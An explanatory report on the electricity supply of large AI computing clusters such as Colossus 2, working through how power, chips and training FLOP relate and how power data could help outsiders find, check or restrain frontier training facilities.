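# The Power Supply of Large AI Computing Clusters and Its Use in Governing Them

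## Why electricity matters to the oversight of AI computing

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that SpaceX runs to train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by the research organisation Epoch AI based on satellite images and company filings, estimates the capacity of the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking places Colossus 2 second, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and ahead of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. The order of the three is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

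The electricity comes from gas and, since late 2026, the public grid. Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, powered the site as its computing capacity grew from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 946 megawatts the following June. *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (SpaceXSI, 2026), a statement by SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI), lists 69 temporary turbines there. The company has agreed to remove them all by July 2027, as a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 megawatts) replaces them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power supplier, had connected the site to its grid by the start of December 2026. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the additional supply at almost a gigawatt and that TVA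 did not confirm the figure.

The power supply of a large AI computing cluster is hard to hide. Building it requires permits, turbines and power lines, and the electricity passes through equipment that can measure it. Researchers have therefore proposed using electricity to help outsiders oversee the largest AI facilities. In such a scheme, the operator is the company or state that runs the facility, and the verifier is an outside party that checks what the operator does without relying on the operator's own account.

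### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Energy is the total electricity used over a period. Equipment drawing one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh).

A facility's installed capacity is the most power its equipment can draw, and its average load is the power it actually draws, averaged over a period. A facility with an installed capacity of 100 MW and an average load of 70 MW over a day uses 70 × 24 = 1,680 MWh that day, compared with 2,400 MWh at full capacity. Similarly, a 100 MW power plant can supply 100 MW but may supply much less on a given day.

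Public figures for AI facilities are nearly always capacities, even where the label suggests otherwise. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed in June 2026 before offering shares to the public, gives a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March for Colossus 2 and its older neighbour, Colossus. The company calculates this figure by multiplying the number of chips in its data centres by the power each needs, and it warns that the result does not represent actual consumption. Skidmore points out that a company can also install chips before it has the electricity to switch them on. A company with a gigawatt of installed chips may therefore be able to run only some of them today, and may be running fewer still at any given moment.

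Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW and SpaceX's figure of 1.0 gigawatt cover only the IT load, which is the power that chips, servers and network equipment draw. The whole facility needs more, because cooling uses power and some electricity is lost on the way to the chips. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 MW of IT load requires another 20 MW for everything else.

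When Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it assumes a PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. For Colossus 2, a PUE of 1.2 gives a total of 1,135 MW and a PUE of 1.4 gives 1,324 MW. The 189 MW difference is enough to power a large data centre. The comparison with San Diego is also loose. It compares the data centre's capacity with the city's average load, which makes the data centre look larger relative to the city, but it leaves out the data centre's cooling, which makes it look smaller.

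### Clusters and the work they do

AI developers do most of their computing on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar designs. A cluster is a large number of these chips in one facility, networked so that they can work on one job. "Data centre" is a broader term. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and contain AI hardware, whether or not a network joins them. A site's total power is therefore an upper limit on the power of any one cluster inside it. SpaceX is making a claim about both the network and the electricity when it calls its installation a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

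To train a model, chips repeatedly process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do both. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of Colossus 2. A frontier training facility is a site whose cluster is large enough to train the most capable AI models of its time, whether or not the operator uses it for that purpose.

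The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. People use nearly the same abbreviation for FLOP per second, the rate at which a chip can work. A chip with a peak rate of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second rarely reaches it, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it averages 400 trillion on a job, its utilisation is 40%. Utilisation does not directly measure electricity use. The same chip could be drawing most of its rated power while doing 40% of its rated arithmetic, since moving data takes power too.

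### How the electricity reaches a facility

A facility with an ordinary grid connection gets power from a public network supplied by many power plants, and a utility meters how much it draws. The first Colossus initially got at least part of its power this way. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, cites a document from the local utility showing that the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for 150 MW more.

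Behind-the-meter generation is the production of electricity on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The power goes straight to the facility, so it does not appear in the utility's readings. For example, lines carry power from the Southaven turbines directly to the Colossus 2 buildings. A site with this kind of generation can also have a grid connection, as Colossus 2 now does.

An off-grid facility has no connection to the public grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which draws on more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW each, found that the developers of the largest ones intend to build and operate their own off-grid supply. Others plan to combine the grid with smaller on-site plants. Some of the announced campuses may never be built.

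Backup generation consists of the generators and batteries that power a facility when its main supply fails. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported 150 MW of batteries at the first Colossus, for outages and times of high demand. That figure is the most power the batteries can supply at once. How long they can supply it depends on how much energy they store. If they held 300 MWh, for example, they could supply 150 MW for two hours.

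Dedicated generation is a power plant that serves one facility. The plant can be physically connected to the facility, as at Southaven, or it can feed the public grid under a contract for its output while the customer draws from that grid somewhere else. *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power* (Corio, 2025) describes an arrangement of the second kind for Google. Kairos Power, a reactor developer, is to sell TVA 50 MW of nuclear power from a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, starting in 2030. TVA's grid, rather than a direct line from the reactor, supplies Google's data centres.

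If the Oak Ridge reactor stopped for a month, Google's data centres would keep running because TVA would cover the shortfall from its other plants. If the Southaven turbines had stopped in the summer of 2026, before TVA connected Colossus 2, the site would have had to use batteries or shut chips down. Press accounts often describe both plants as "powering" data centres. But learning about a cluster from a power plant, or stopping the cluster by stopping the plant, can work only if the cluster depends on that plant.

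### Why rules attach to computing power

Interest in using electricity to oversee AI computing follows from an older interest in using chips. Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute". Algorithms and data are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost, but compute requires physical chips, which their owner has to buy, house and supply with electricity.

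*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical proposals by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sums up the case in three properties of compute. Compute is detectable because large training runs need physical infrastructure and a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning a government can deny someone access to it, for instance by controlling chip exports. It is also quantifiable, since one can count FLOP, whereas the quality of an algorithm has no agreed unit. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds that the supply of compute is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

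For this reason, some laws set compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to society at large. A 2023 US executive order also tied reporting duties to compute until it was revoked in January 2025. Regulators cannot know before training what a model will be able to do, but a developer can estimate how many FLOP the training will take, so these thresholds filter models by compute as a rough guide to capability.

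There is disagreement about how rough the threshold is. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was well above it a few years ago. The threshold also stays fixed while the compute used for frontier models grows. Ansari notes that this compute has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, but at that pace the increase would offset less than two years of growth.

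A more practical objection is that the figures come from the developers themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking them. An outsider might be able to observe a cluster's power supply without relying on the developer's account. However, power is a rate, while the threshold is a total amount of computation. A cluster with ten times as many chips can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a tenth of the time, at about ten times the power, so the legal threshold can't be converted into megawatts without knowing the chips, their utilisation and the length of the run.

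The argument from detectability also assumes that large training runs will stay in large facilities. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume the opposite in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They suppose that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case oversight would have to cover small sites as well. They call the assumption deliberately pessimistic and say they made it so that their proposals would still work if it came true.

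### Finding, checking and restraining

Electricity could help a verifier find facilities, check what they compute, or restrain them. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Ansari similarly sorts hardware-based proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement, but puts both detecting large clusters and classifying their work under monitoring. Those two are better kept apart here, because a satellite image of a new power plant may be good evidence that a large facility exists without indicating what its chips are doing.

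Finding a facility means establishing that it exists, where it is and roughly how large it is. Outsiders do this using evidence such as turbines, cooling equipment, power lines and permit applications. Judging how well this works requires knowing how many facilities they miss, especially those that operators have tried to hide, and how often they mistake a factory or an ordinary data centre for an AI cluster. Counting successful finds is not enough, because the count leaves out the facilities they missed.

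Checking a facility means learning about its computation, such as whether the chips are training a model or serving users, or whether a declared pause in training is real. Harack and colleagues think that states can use satellites and other means of their own to observe, in broad terms, another state's investment in compute and power, but cannot reliably learn in this way what the chips compute. Closer measurement needs the operator's cooperation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect tampering and report how much energy individual chips use over time, but concedes that such meters could not show what is being computed. Evidence of what power measurements can reveal about a computation comes from experiments on known workloads, including some that the operator has deliberately disguised. Those experiments also have to report the false-alarm rate, the share of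 permitted activity that the detector wrongly flags, because a detector could catch every violation by flagging all activity.

Restraining a cluster through its electricity means limiting or cutting off the supply, which works only under three conditions. An authority must have the legal power to order it. The order must cover every source the facility can draw on. The loss of power must also hold back the training, which it will not do for long if the operator can move the job to another site. None of these conditions depends on how well a meter can recognise training. Covering every source became harder at Colossus 2 in late 2026. TVA could now disconnect its line, but the site would still have the turbines in Mississippi. Their permanent replacement, at 1.2 gigawatts, would nearly cover the site's present needs by itself.

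## How much power a training cluster needs

To estimate the power a training run needs, start with the amount of computation and work outwards to the electricity meter. The first step gives the number of chips:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak rate per chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

The second step gives the power of the facility around them:

facility power = chips × IT power per chip × PUE

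IT power per chip is one chip's share of the whole IT load, including the power used by the rest of the server and the network. The example below is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, that lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation. It uses the H100, a GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022.

### From FLOP to chips

NVIDIA's datasheet lists a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. The figure has an asterisk because it applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros that fall in a regular pattern. The rate for ordinary, "dense" calculations is half as high, about 990 trillion. NVIDIA (2022) gave both rates when it announced the chip, as preliminary values of 1,000 and 2,000 trillion. Using the sparse rate to estimate how many chips a training run needs gives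 half the correct number.

At 40% utilisation, each H100 performs about 396 trillion FLOP per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip completes 3.42 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chips.

The operator chooses how long the run takes. With 58,000 chips the same run would take 50 days, and with 14,500 it would take 200. The total energy stays the same as long as utilisation does, so megawatt-hours are a better measure of the size of a finished run than megawatts.

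The power needed also depends on the number format. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the H100 work twice as fast. If the run kept 40% utilisation at the higher peak rate, it would need only about 14,600 chips. Both versions of the run use the same number of FLOP, so a legal threshold set in FLOP applies equally to both, even though the 8-bit version needs half the electricity.

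### From chips to megawatts

If each H100 accounts for an average of 1.4 kilowatts (kW) at the facility's meter, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run draws 29,000 × 1.4 kW, or about 41 MW. Over 100 days (2,400 hours), it uses about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The manufacturer's documents suggest that 1.4 kW is reasonable as an average but too low as a capacity. NVIDIA gives the chip a maximum of 700 watts, which the operator can set lower. The chip also needs processors, memory, fans and network cards around it. NVIDIA puts the maximum for its own server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. (The server contains six power supplies of 3.3 kW each, but adding them up would overstate its needs, because some are spares.)

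Epoch AI's method adds another 14% for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them, which brings the IT power to 1.45 kW per chip. The total is 1.74 kW with a PUE of 1.2 and 2.03 kW with a PUE of 1.4, so the 29,000 chips would need a facility with 51 to 60 MW of capacity. For the average to be 1.4 kW, the equipment would have to draw about 70 to 80% of its maximum.

Epoch AI's methods differ on this point. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which covers an older database of GPU clusters, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to account for the server and the network switches. This factor is the ratio of 1.275 kW to 700 watts, so it adds nothing for switches outside the server. The method gives 1.5 to 1.8 kW per chip at the same two PUE values, and lowers the bottom of the range for the whole facility to 45 MW.

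These overheads are large in newer systems too. For NVIDIA's GB200, which pairs GPUs with ordinary processors, Epoch AI multiplies the GPUs' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which gives a combined factor of 2.44. Of every 100 watts that enter such a facility at peak operation, about 41 reach the GPUs, 30 go to the rest of the IT equipment, and 29 go to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The factors come largely from reference designs, and Epoch AI warns that real buildings may differ. Cooling systems alone can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

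### The same run on newer chips

The first cluster at Colossus 2, which started up in October 2025, shows how much a newer chip changes the result. SpaceX's prospectus describes it as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power and estimates an IT load of 239 MW, or 2.17 kW per chip.

A "processor" here is one GPU, although NVIDIA also uses the name GB200 for a unit with two. The power figure works out at 1.9 kW of server power per processor, and a standard rack holds 72 GPUs. The rack would therefore draw 137 kW if each processor is one GPU, and 69 kW if each is a pair. Only the first fits the figure of more than 100 kW in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

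Epoch AI compares chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic. It counts the cluster as 278,000 H100-equivalents, so each new GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s. The example run would then need about 11,600 of the new GPUs instead of 29,000 H100s, assuming that utilisation is the same and that the new GPUs are also 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

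Each of the new chips uses more power than an H100, but the IT capacity needed for the run falls by 41%, from about 43 MW to 25 MW. If both generations averaged the same share of their maximum power, the run would draw 24 MW at the meter instead of 41 MW and use 58 GWh instead of 98 GWh. The 41% is approximate because the H100 figures come from the manufacturer's specifications, while the GB200 figures come from Epoch AI's reading of an operator's rounded numbers.

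Efficiency does not improve with every new product. SpaceX's second cluster has 110,000 of the later GB300 processors and 220 MW of compute power. Epoch AI rates it at 278,000 H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the GB300 needs slightly more electricity for the same work, though it may do better on other measures.

Computing per megawatt also varies between chipmakers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. If that figure is IT power, as it is for SpaceX's Colossus 2, the site has 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 690 for an H100 cluster by the calculation above and about 1,175 for Colossus 2 as a whole. The same limit in megawatts would therefore allow less computing at Huawei's site than at Colossus 2, and would allow more at both as their owners installed more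 efficient chips.

### From megawatts back to FLOP

A verifier who knows a site's power but little else has to run the calculation in reverse:

training FLOP = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

For a facility that draws 100 MW for 100 days, the table gives a plausible range for each unknown and the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates that result. The PUE values are Epoch AI's defaults, and the hardware range runs from Horinger to Colossus 2. The ranges for utilisation and for the share of chips used in the run are illustrative assumptions.

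| Unknown | Range | Factor between low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | 476 to 1,175 | 2.5 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.7 |
| Share of the chips working on the run | 10% to 100% | 10 |

If every chip works on the training run, the first four unknowns put its total compute between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an almost tenfold range. The low estimate assumes a PUE of 1.4, the less efficient hardware, 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. The high estimate uses the other end of each range.

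Because the share of chips used for training is also uncertain, the same electricity bill is compatible with amounts of training computation that differ by a factor of about 96. The amount ranges from 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, if 10% of the chips are used, to more than 80 times the threshold if the whole facility is used.

The table leaves out two more unknowns. First, the calculation assumes that the chips draw their full rated power. If they draw less, the same 100 MW supplies more chips. Second, the 100 MW may be an outside estimate of capacity rather than a meter reading. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, would then widen the range by another factor of two.

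A verifier can reduce some of these uncertainties. Purchase records or an inspection could establish the type of chip, which is the largest technical unknown, and the operator's engineers could document the PUE. The length of the run is harder to establish, because a site may draw steady power for a year while one job ends and another begins. The share of chips used in the run is even harder to establish.

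### Why total power does not separate training from inference

A meter on the whole site measures the combined power draw of every chip that is switched on, whatever its job. Epoch AI notes that a site can run many jobs in parallel or divide its chips among several users. Two sites could each draw 500 MW all year, one for a single training run and the other for millions of chatbot conversations.

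At the largest sites, a run that matters to a regulator may use only a small share of the power. The example run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 2.6% of the chips at Colossus 2 for 100 days. It would take 26 days on 10% of the chips and less than three days on all of them. These figures assume 16-bit numbers, and using 8-bit numbers would halve the times.

An industry average is a poor guide to how any particular site is used. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue on AI and energy, cites some estimates that inference uses 80 to 90% of AI computing power. If Colossus 2 matched that average, the remaining 10 to 20% of its computing power could still complete the example run in two to four weeks. An operator could therefore truthfully describe a site as mainly for inference while using it to train a model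 far above the EU's threshold.

### How large the clusters have become

The largest operating sites have an estimated IT capacity of about a gigawatt, and their ranking changes quickly. Colossus 2 ranked first in an earlier version of Epoch AI's database, but New Carlisle had overtaken it by November 2026.

Planned clusters are much larger. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028, 1,925 MW for New Carlisle in the same year and 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027. It lists planned sites only when construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion, so its projections are more reliable than most announcements. Uptime Institute, which counts announced projects more broadly, finds that North America accounts for 80% of the power proposed in 2025.

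Company announcements can differ from what has been built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company statements with satellite images of the first Colossus and of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, found that the performance of the leading AI systems had doubled every nine months, through both more chips and better ones. In a newer series, Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two series cover different periods and may define a system differently, so the shorter doubling time is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

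Comparing SpaceX's two sites gives a rough estimate of how much growth in computing capacity came from more power and how much from better chips. The first Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. If they were all H100s, they needed about 145 MW of IT power. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had 11 times the computing capacity on 6.5 times the power. More efficient chips accounted for the remaining factor of 1.7. Power doubled about every eight months over those 21 months, but two sites are too few to establish a general trend.

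More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a training run of a given size, but developers have made their runs larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of four to five each year. The efficiency gain from the H100 to the GB200 offset less than half a year of that growth.

Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that training a single frontier model will require 5 gigawatts by 2027. Even the Wisconsin site, at its full planned size and with a PUE of 1.4, would have a total capacity of about 3.2 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt run would therefore have to spread over several sites, and no single meter would measure all the power it used. Anthropic made the estimate while arguing for more electricity supply in the United States, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

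### One run in the world's electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, is the usual source for global data centre electricity use. Tanner and colleagues give its figure for 2024 as about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), which is about 1.5% of the world's electricity and equivalent to a constant draw of 47 gigawatts. The United States accounted for 45% of this use. In its base case, the IEA projects 945 TWh for 2030 and 1,200 TWh for 2035.

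These totals cover all data centre work, including web hosting and storage. They are also uncertain, because companies disclose little and count in different ways. Another estimate in the same briefing is that data centres could use 1,050 TWh as early as 2026, more than the IEA expects for 2030.

For AI chips alone, Epoch AI estimates a total power demand of about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies the rated power of all the chips that the major makers had sold as of 2025 by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. At full power all year, those chips and the supporting equipment would use 263 TWh. Their actual use was lower, since chips spend some time idle or below their rated power, and some of those sold may not have been running yet.

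The example run's 98 GWh is about 0.02% of the IEA's total for 2024. Colossus 2 would use about 9.9 TWh, or 2.4% of that total, if it ran at full capacity all year with a PUE of 1.2. National or global electricity statistics are therefore far too coarse to reveal a training run, although a cluster doing a run the size of the example would be a large customer for a local utility.

### Why the power swings about once a second

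A cluster's load rises and falls during training because the chips work in step, although the calculations so far have treated it as steady. Each chip, or group of chips, processes its own portion of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over the network, so they all begin the next batch with the same updated model. They draw more power while computing than while communicating, and the repeated alternation between these two phases is called the iteration cycle.

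No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so thousands of chips reach the communication phase at nearly the same moment. If one server in a job fails, the job stops on all of them, according to NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*. A single fault can therefore remove most of a large run's electrical load at once.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the cycle mathematically to study its effect on power grids. In the model, a training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, and the length of individual cycles varies by about 10% around the run's usual length. The chips compute for 55 to 80% of each cycle and synchronise for the rest, when power falls by an average of 30%.

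If a cluster draws about 100 MW for the 0.7 seconds of each one-second iteration that it spends computing, and about 70 MW for the other 0.3 seconds, its average load is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW. A utility meter that records only hourly energy use would register 91 MWh each hour and would not show the swing between 70 and 100 MW.

The swing is large because the chips are synchronised. In the H100 example, a 30% drop is about 0.44 kW per chip, or nearly 13 MW when 29,000 chips drop together. If the chips went through the same cycle at random times, most of the rises and falls would cancel out. The total fluctuation would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, to something like 75 kW.

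*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the work of inference keeps changing, with no fixed rhythm, because systems serving users add and remove requests at every step. Proposals to detect training with a power meter are based on this difference between inference and training.

The swing is harder to see when the site is also running other jobs. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job at full capacity, a 30% drop would be 284 MW. The example run on GB200 chips would swing by only about 7.5 MW, less than 1% of the site's IT capacity. Cooling equipment doesn't turn on and off every second, so it adds a steady load that makes the swing a smaller share of the total. Batteries and other equipment between the chips and the meter can also smooth the swing.

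The rhythm also drifts as the job's speed changes. Kimpson and colleagues collect evidence that overheating chips and congested networks can cut a job's speed by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 to 2%. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, has a slower cycle of 0.3 to 0.7 repetitions per second, but a much deeper drop in power, of about 80%.

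All these values describe a model, and nobody has published measurements of the full cycle from a cluster the size of Colossus 2. Ko and Zhu took the length of the computing phase from studies of GPUs and the drop in power from earlier research on AI loads. They had some evidence for the frequency from real grids, where monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. Their reason for leaving out inference is weaker. They regarded it as small, intermittent and housed in separate low-power facilities, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that it makes up 80 to 90% of AI computing, or with a site like Colossus 2 that several companies share. At such a site, the share of the total load that swings because of training may be smaller than the model implies.

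Ko and Zhu then fed the fluctuating load into simulations of two North American grids. They found that larger single sites could intensify oscillations across the network, because load that fluctuates at a steady rate can reinforce oscillations at a grid's natural frequencies. On a large grid, many power plants share in balancing the load, but an off-grid site's own generators and batteries have to absorb every fluctuation.

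## Gas plants built at the site

Developers run their own generators mainly because a connection to the grid can take years. The longest waits in Virginia's main data-centre district are seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 Cleanview report by Michael Thomas. The utility AEP Ohio signed no new agreements with data centres between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, large customers had applied for about 226 gigawatts (GW) of connections by November 2025, nearly four times as much as at the end of 2024.

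### What waiting costs

Thomas estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, $17.4 billion for 300 MW of GPU capacity over five years. That is $11.6 million per megawatt per year, which is within Thomas's range. At that rate, a 1 GW site that opens three years late loses about $35 billion in revenue.

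A power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT load costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). At the Nebius rate, the site would bring in that much in just over five months. Holbrook and colleagues also calculate that an AI company selling the output of its own models could earn $100 billion a year from 1 GW, which would cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market and was early in predicting its growth, so their estimate may be optimistic.

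All these figures are revenue, before subtracting the cost of chips and buildings. A developer that can install its chips elsewhere while it waits loses much less. The loss is greatest for a company that already has chips in storage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described this problem in November 2025, saying that Microsoft lacked finished buildings where it could plug its chips in.

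### From the pipeline to the chips

An on-site plant usually gets its gas by pipeline. A firm contract requires the pipeline company to deliver up to a set amount each day, while an interruptible contract lets it cut deliveries when the pipeline is short of capacity. Some sites guard against a supply failure with a second pipeline, a store of liquefied gas, or generators that can also burn another fuel. Trucks can bring compressed gas while a pipeline is being built.

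The generators use the gas to produce electricity. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, combines the output of many generators and disconnects any part that develops a fault. Transformers adjust the voltage, and cables carry the power to the data halls, where power supplies convert it into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Batteries on the same circuits can add or absorb power.

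A delay at any of these stages can hold up the whole site. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, is to have 2.45 GW of on-site generation. Its gas pipeline was due to open on 15 August 2026, but on that date it had no approved route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. They also report strong demand for transformers and switchgear, which data centres need for their own buildings as well as for the power plants.

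An off-grid plant also has to replace two services that a grid normally provides. The first is inertia. The heavy spinning parts of a grid's generators resist changes in speed, which slows changes in the electricity's frequency when load suddenly rises or falls. The second is fault current, the surge during a short circuit that trips circuit breakers. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, while batteries and fuel cells are limited by their electronics to between 1.2 and 2 times. A site that runs only on batteries and fuel cells may therefore need extra spinning machines for its breakers to work reliably.

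### Turbines, piston engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades. The largest, called heavy-duty turbines, produce about 400 MW each. Utilities often install them in a combined cycle, in which the exhaust also boils water to drive a steam turbine. Fermi America, a developer in Texas, has bought three smaller used turbines that together produce 135 MW. It expects more than 200 MW after adding the steam equipment, which is about 50% more electricity from the same gas.

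Despite this advantage, Thomas found only one data-centre project that plans to put heavy-duty turbines on its site. Some customers would have to wait until the early 2030s for delivery, and installation takes another one to two years.

Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines adapted to generate electricity. They produce 30 to 115 MW each and can change their output across their full range in five to eight minutes. GE Vernova sells a 35 MW model on a trailer, which it says it can install in 14 days. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s into 50 MW generators.

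Piston engines work like those in trucks and ships. They produce 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a large site needs hundreds of them. Meta's plant in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 generators of 450 kW each, totaling 366 MW. Thomas describes piston engines as less efficient than the large combined-cycle plants. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day would run about 750 MW of the engines ordered for a planned campus in Hubbard, Texas, which implies an efficiency of about 39%.

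Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They usually convert more of the fuel into electricity than small turbines do, and they emit much less nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog. They cannot follow sudden changes in load by themselves, so Bloom Energy, the main supplier, adds supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate from industry contacts that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they know of has 58 MW.

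| Technology | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Delivery | Response to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | About 400 MW | Highest of the turbines, in a combined cycle | Early 2030s for some orders | Many minutes |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 115 MW | Lower than a combined cycle | After 2030 for many new orders, sooner for used units | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Piston engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | About 39% at Hubbard | 8 to 19 months for one 2 GW order | About 7 seconds for the fastest models |
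| Fuel cell | Small modules grouped in banks | Usually above small turbines | Within a year for one 328 MW order | Needs supercapacitors for sudden changes |

The delivery times for piston engines and fuel cells come from the suppliers' schedules for two orders. The engine order is for Monarch, a campus in West Virginia. Thomas notes that nobody has yet run engines of this type on such a scale.

### How batteries absorb the swings

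Even a piston engine that reaches full power in seven seconds is too slow to follow the iteration cycle, which repeats about once a second. The generator's spinning mass can briefly cover the difference, but doing so changes its speed. At the first Colossus, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can twist the shaft between a turbine and its generator back and forth until it wears out. Holbrook and colleagues report that this problem led xAI, now part of SpaceX, to install its first 150 MW of batteries there.

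In the earlier example of a cluster that alternates between 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, a battery lets the generators run steadily at the average load of 91 MW. It supplies the missing 9 MW while the chips compute and absorbs the surplus 21 MW while they communicate. Leaving out losses, the energy in and out is the same:

9 MW × 0.7 seconds = 21 MW × 0.3 seconds = 6.3 megajoules, or 1.75 kWh

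If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job at full capacity, a battery would have to absorb about 200 MW during each communication phase but store only about 17 kWh, less than most electric cars can hold. For this purpose, the power a battery can deliver or absorb matters much more than the energy it can store.

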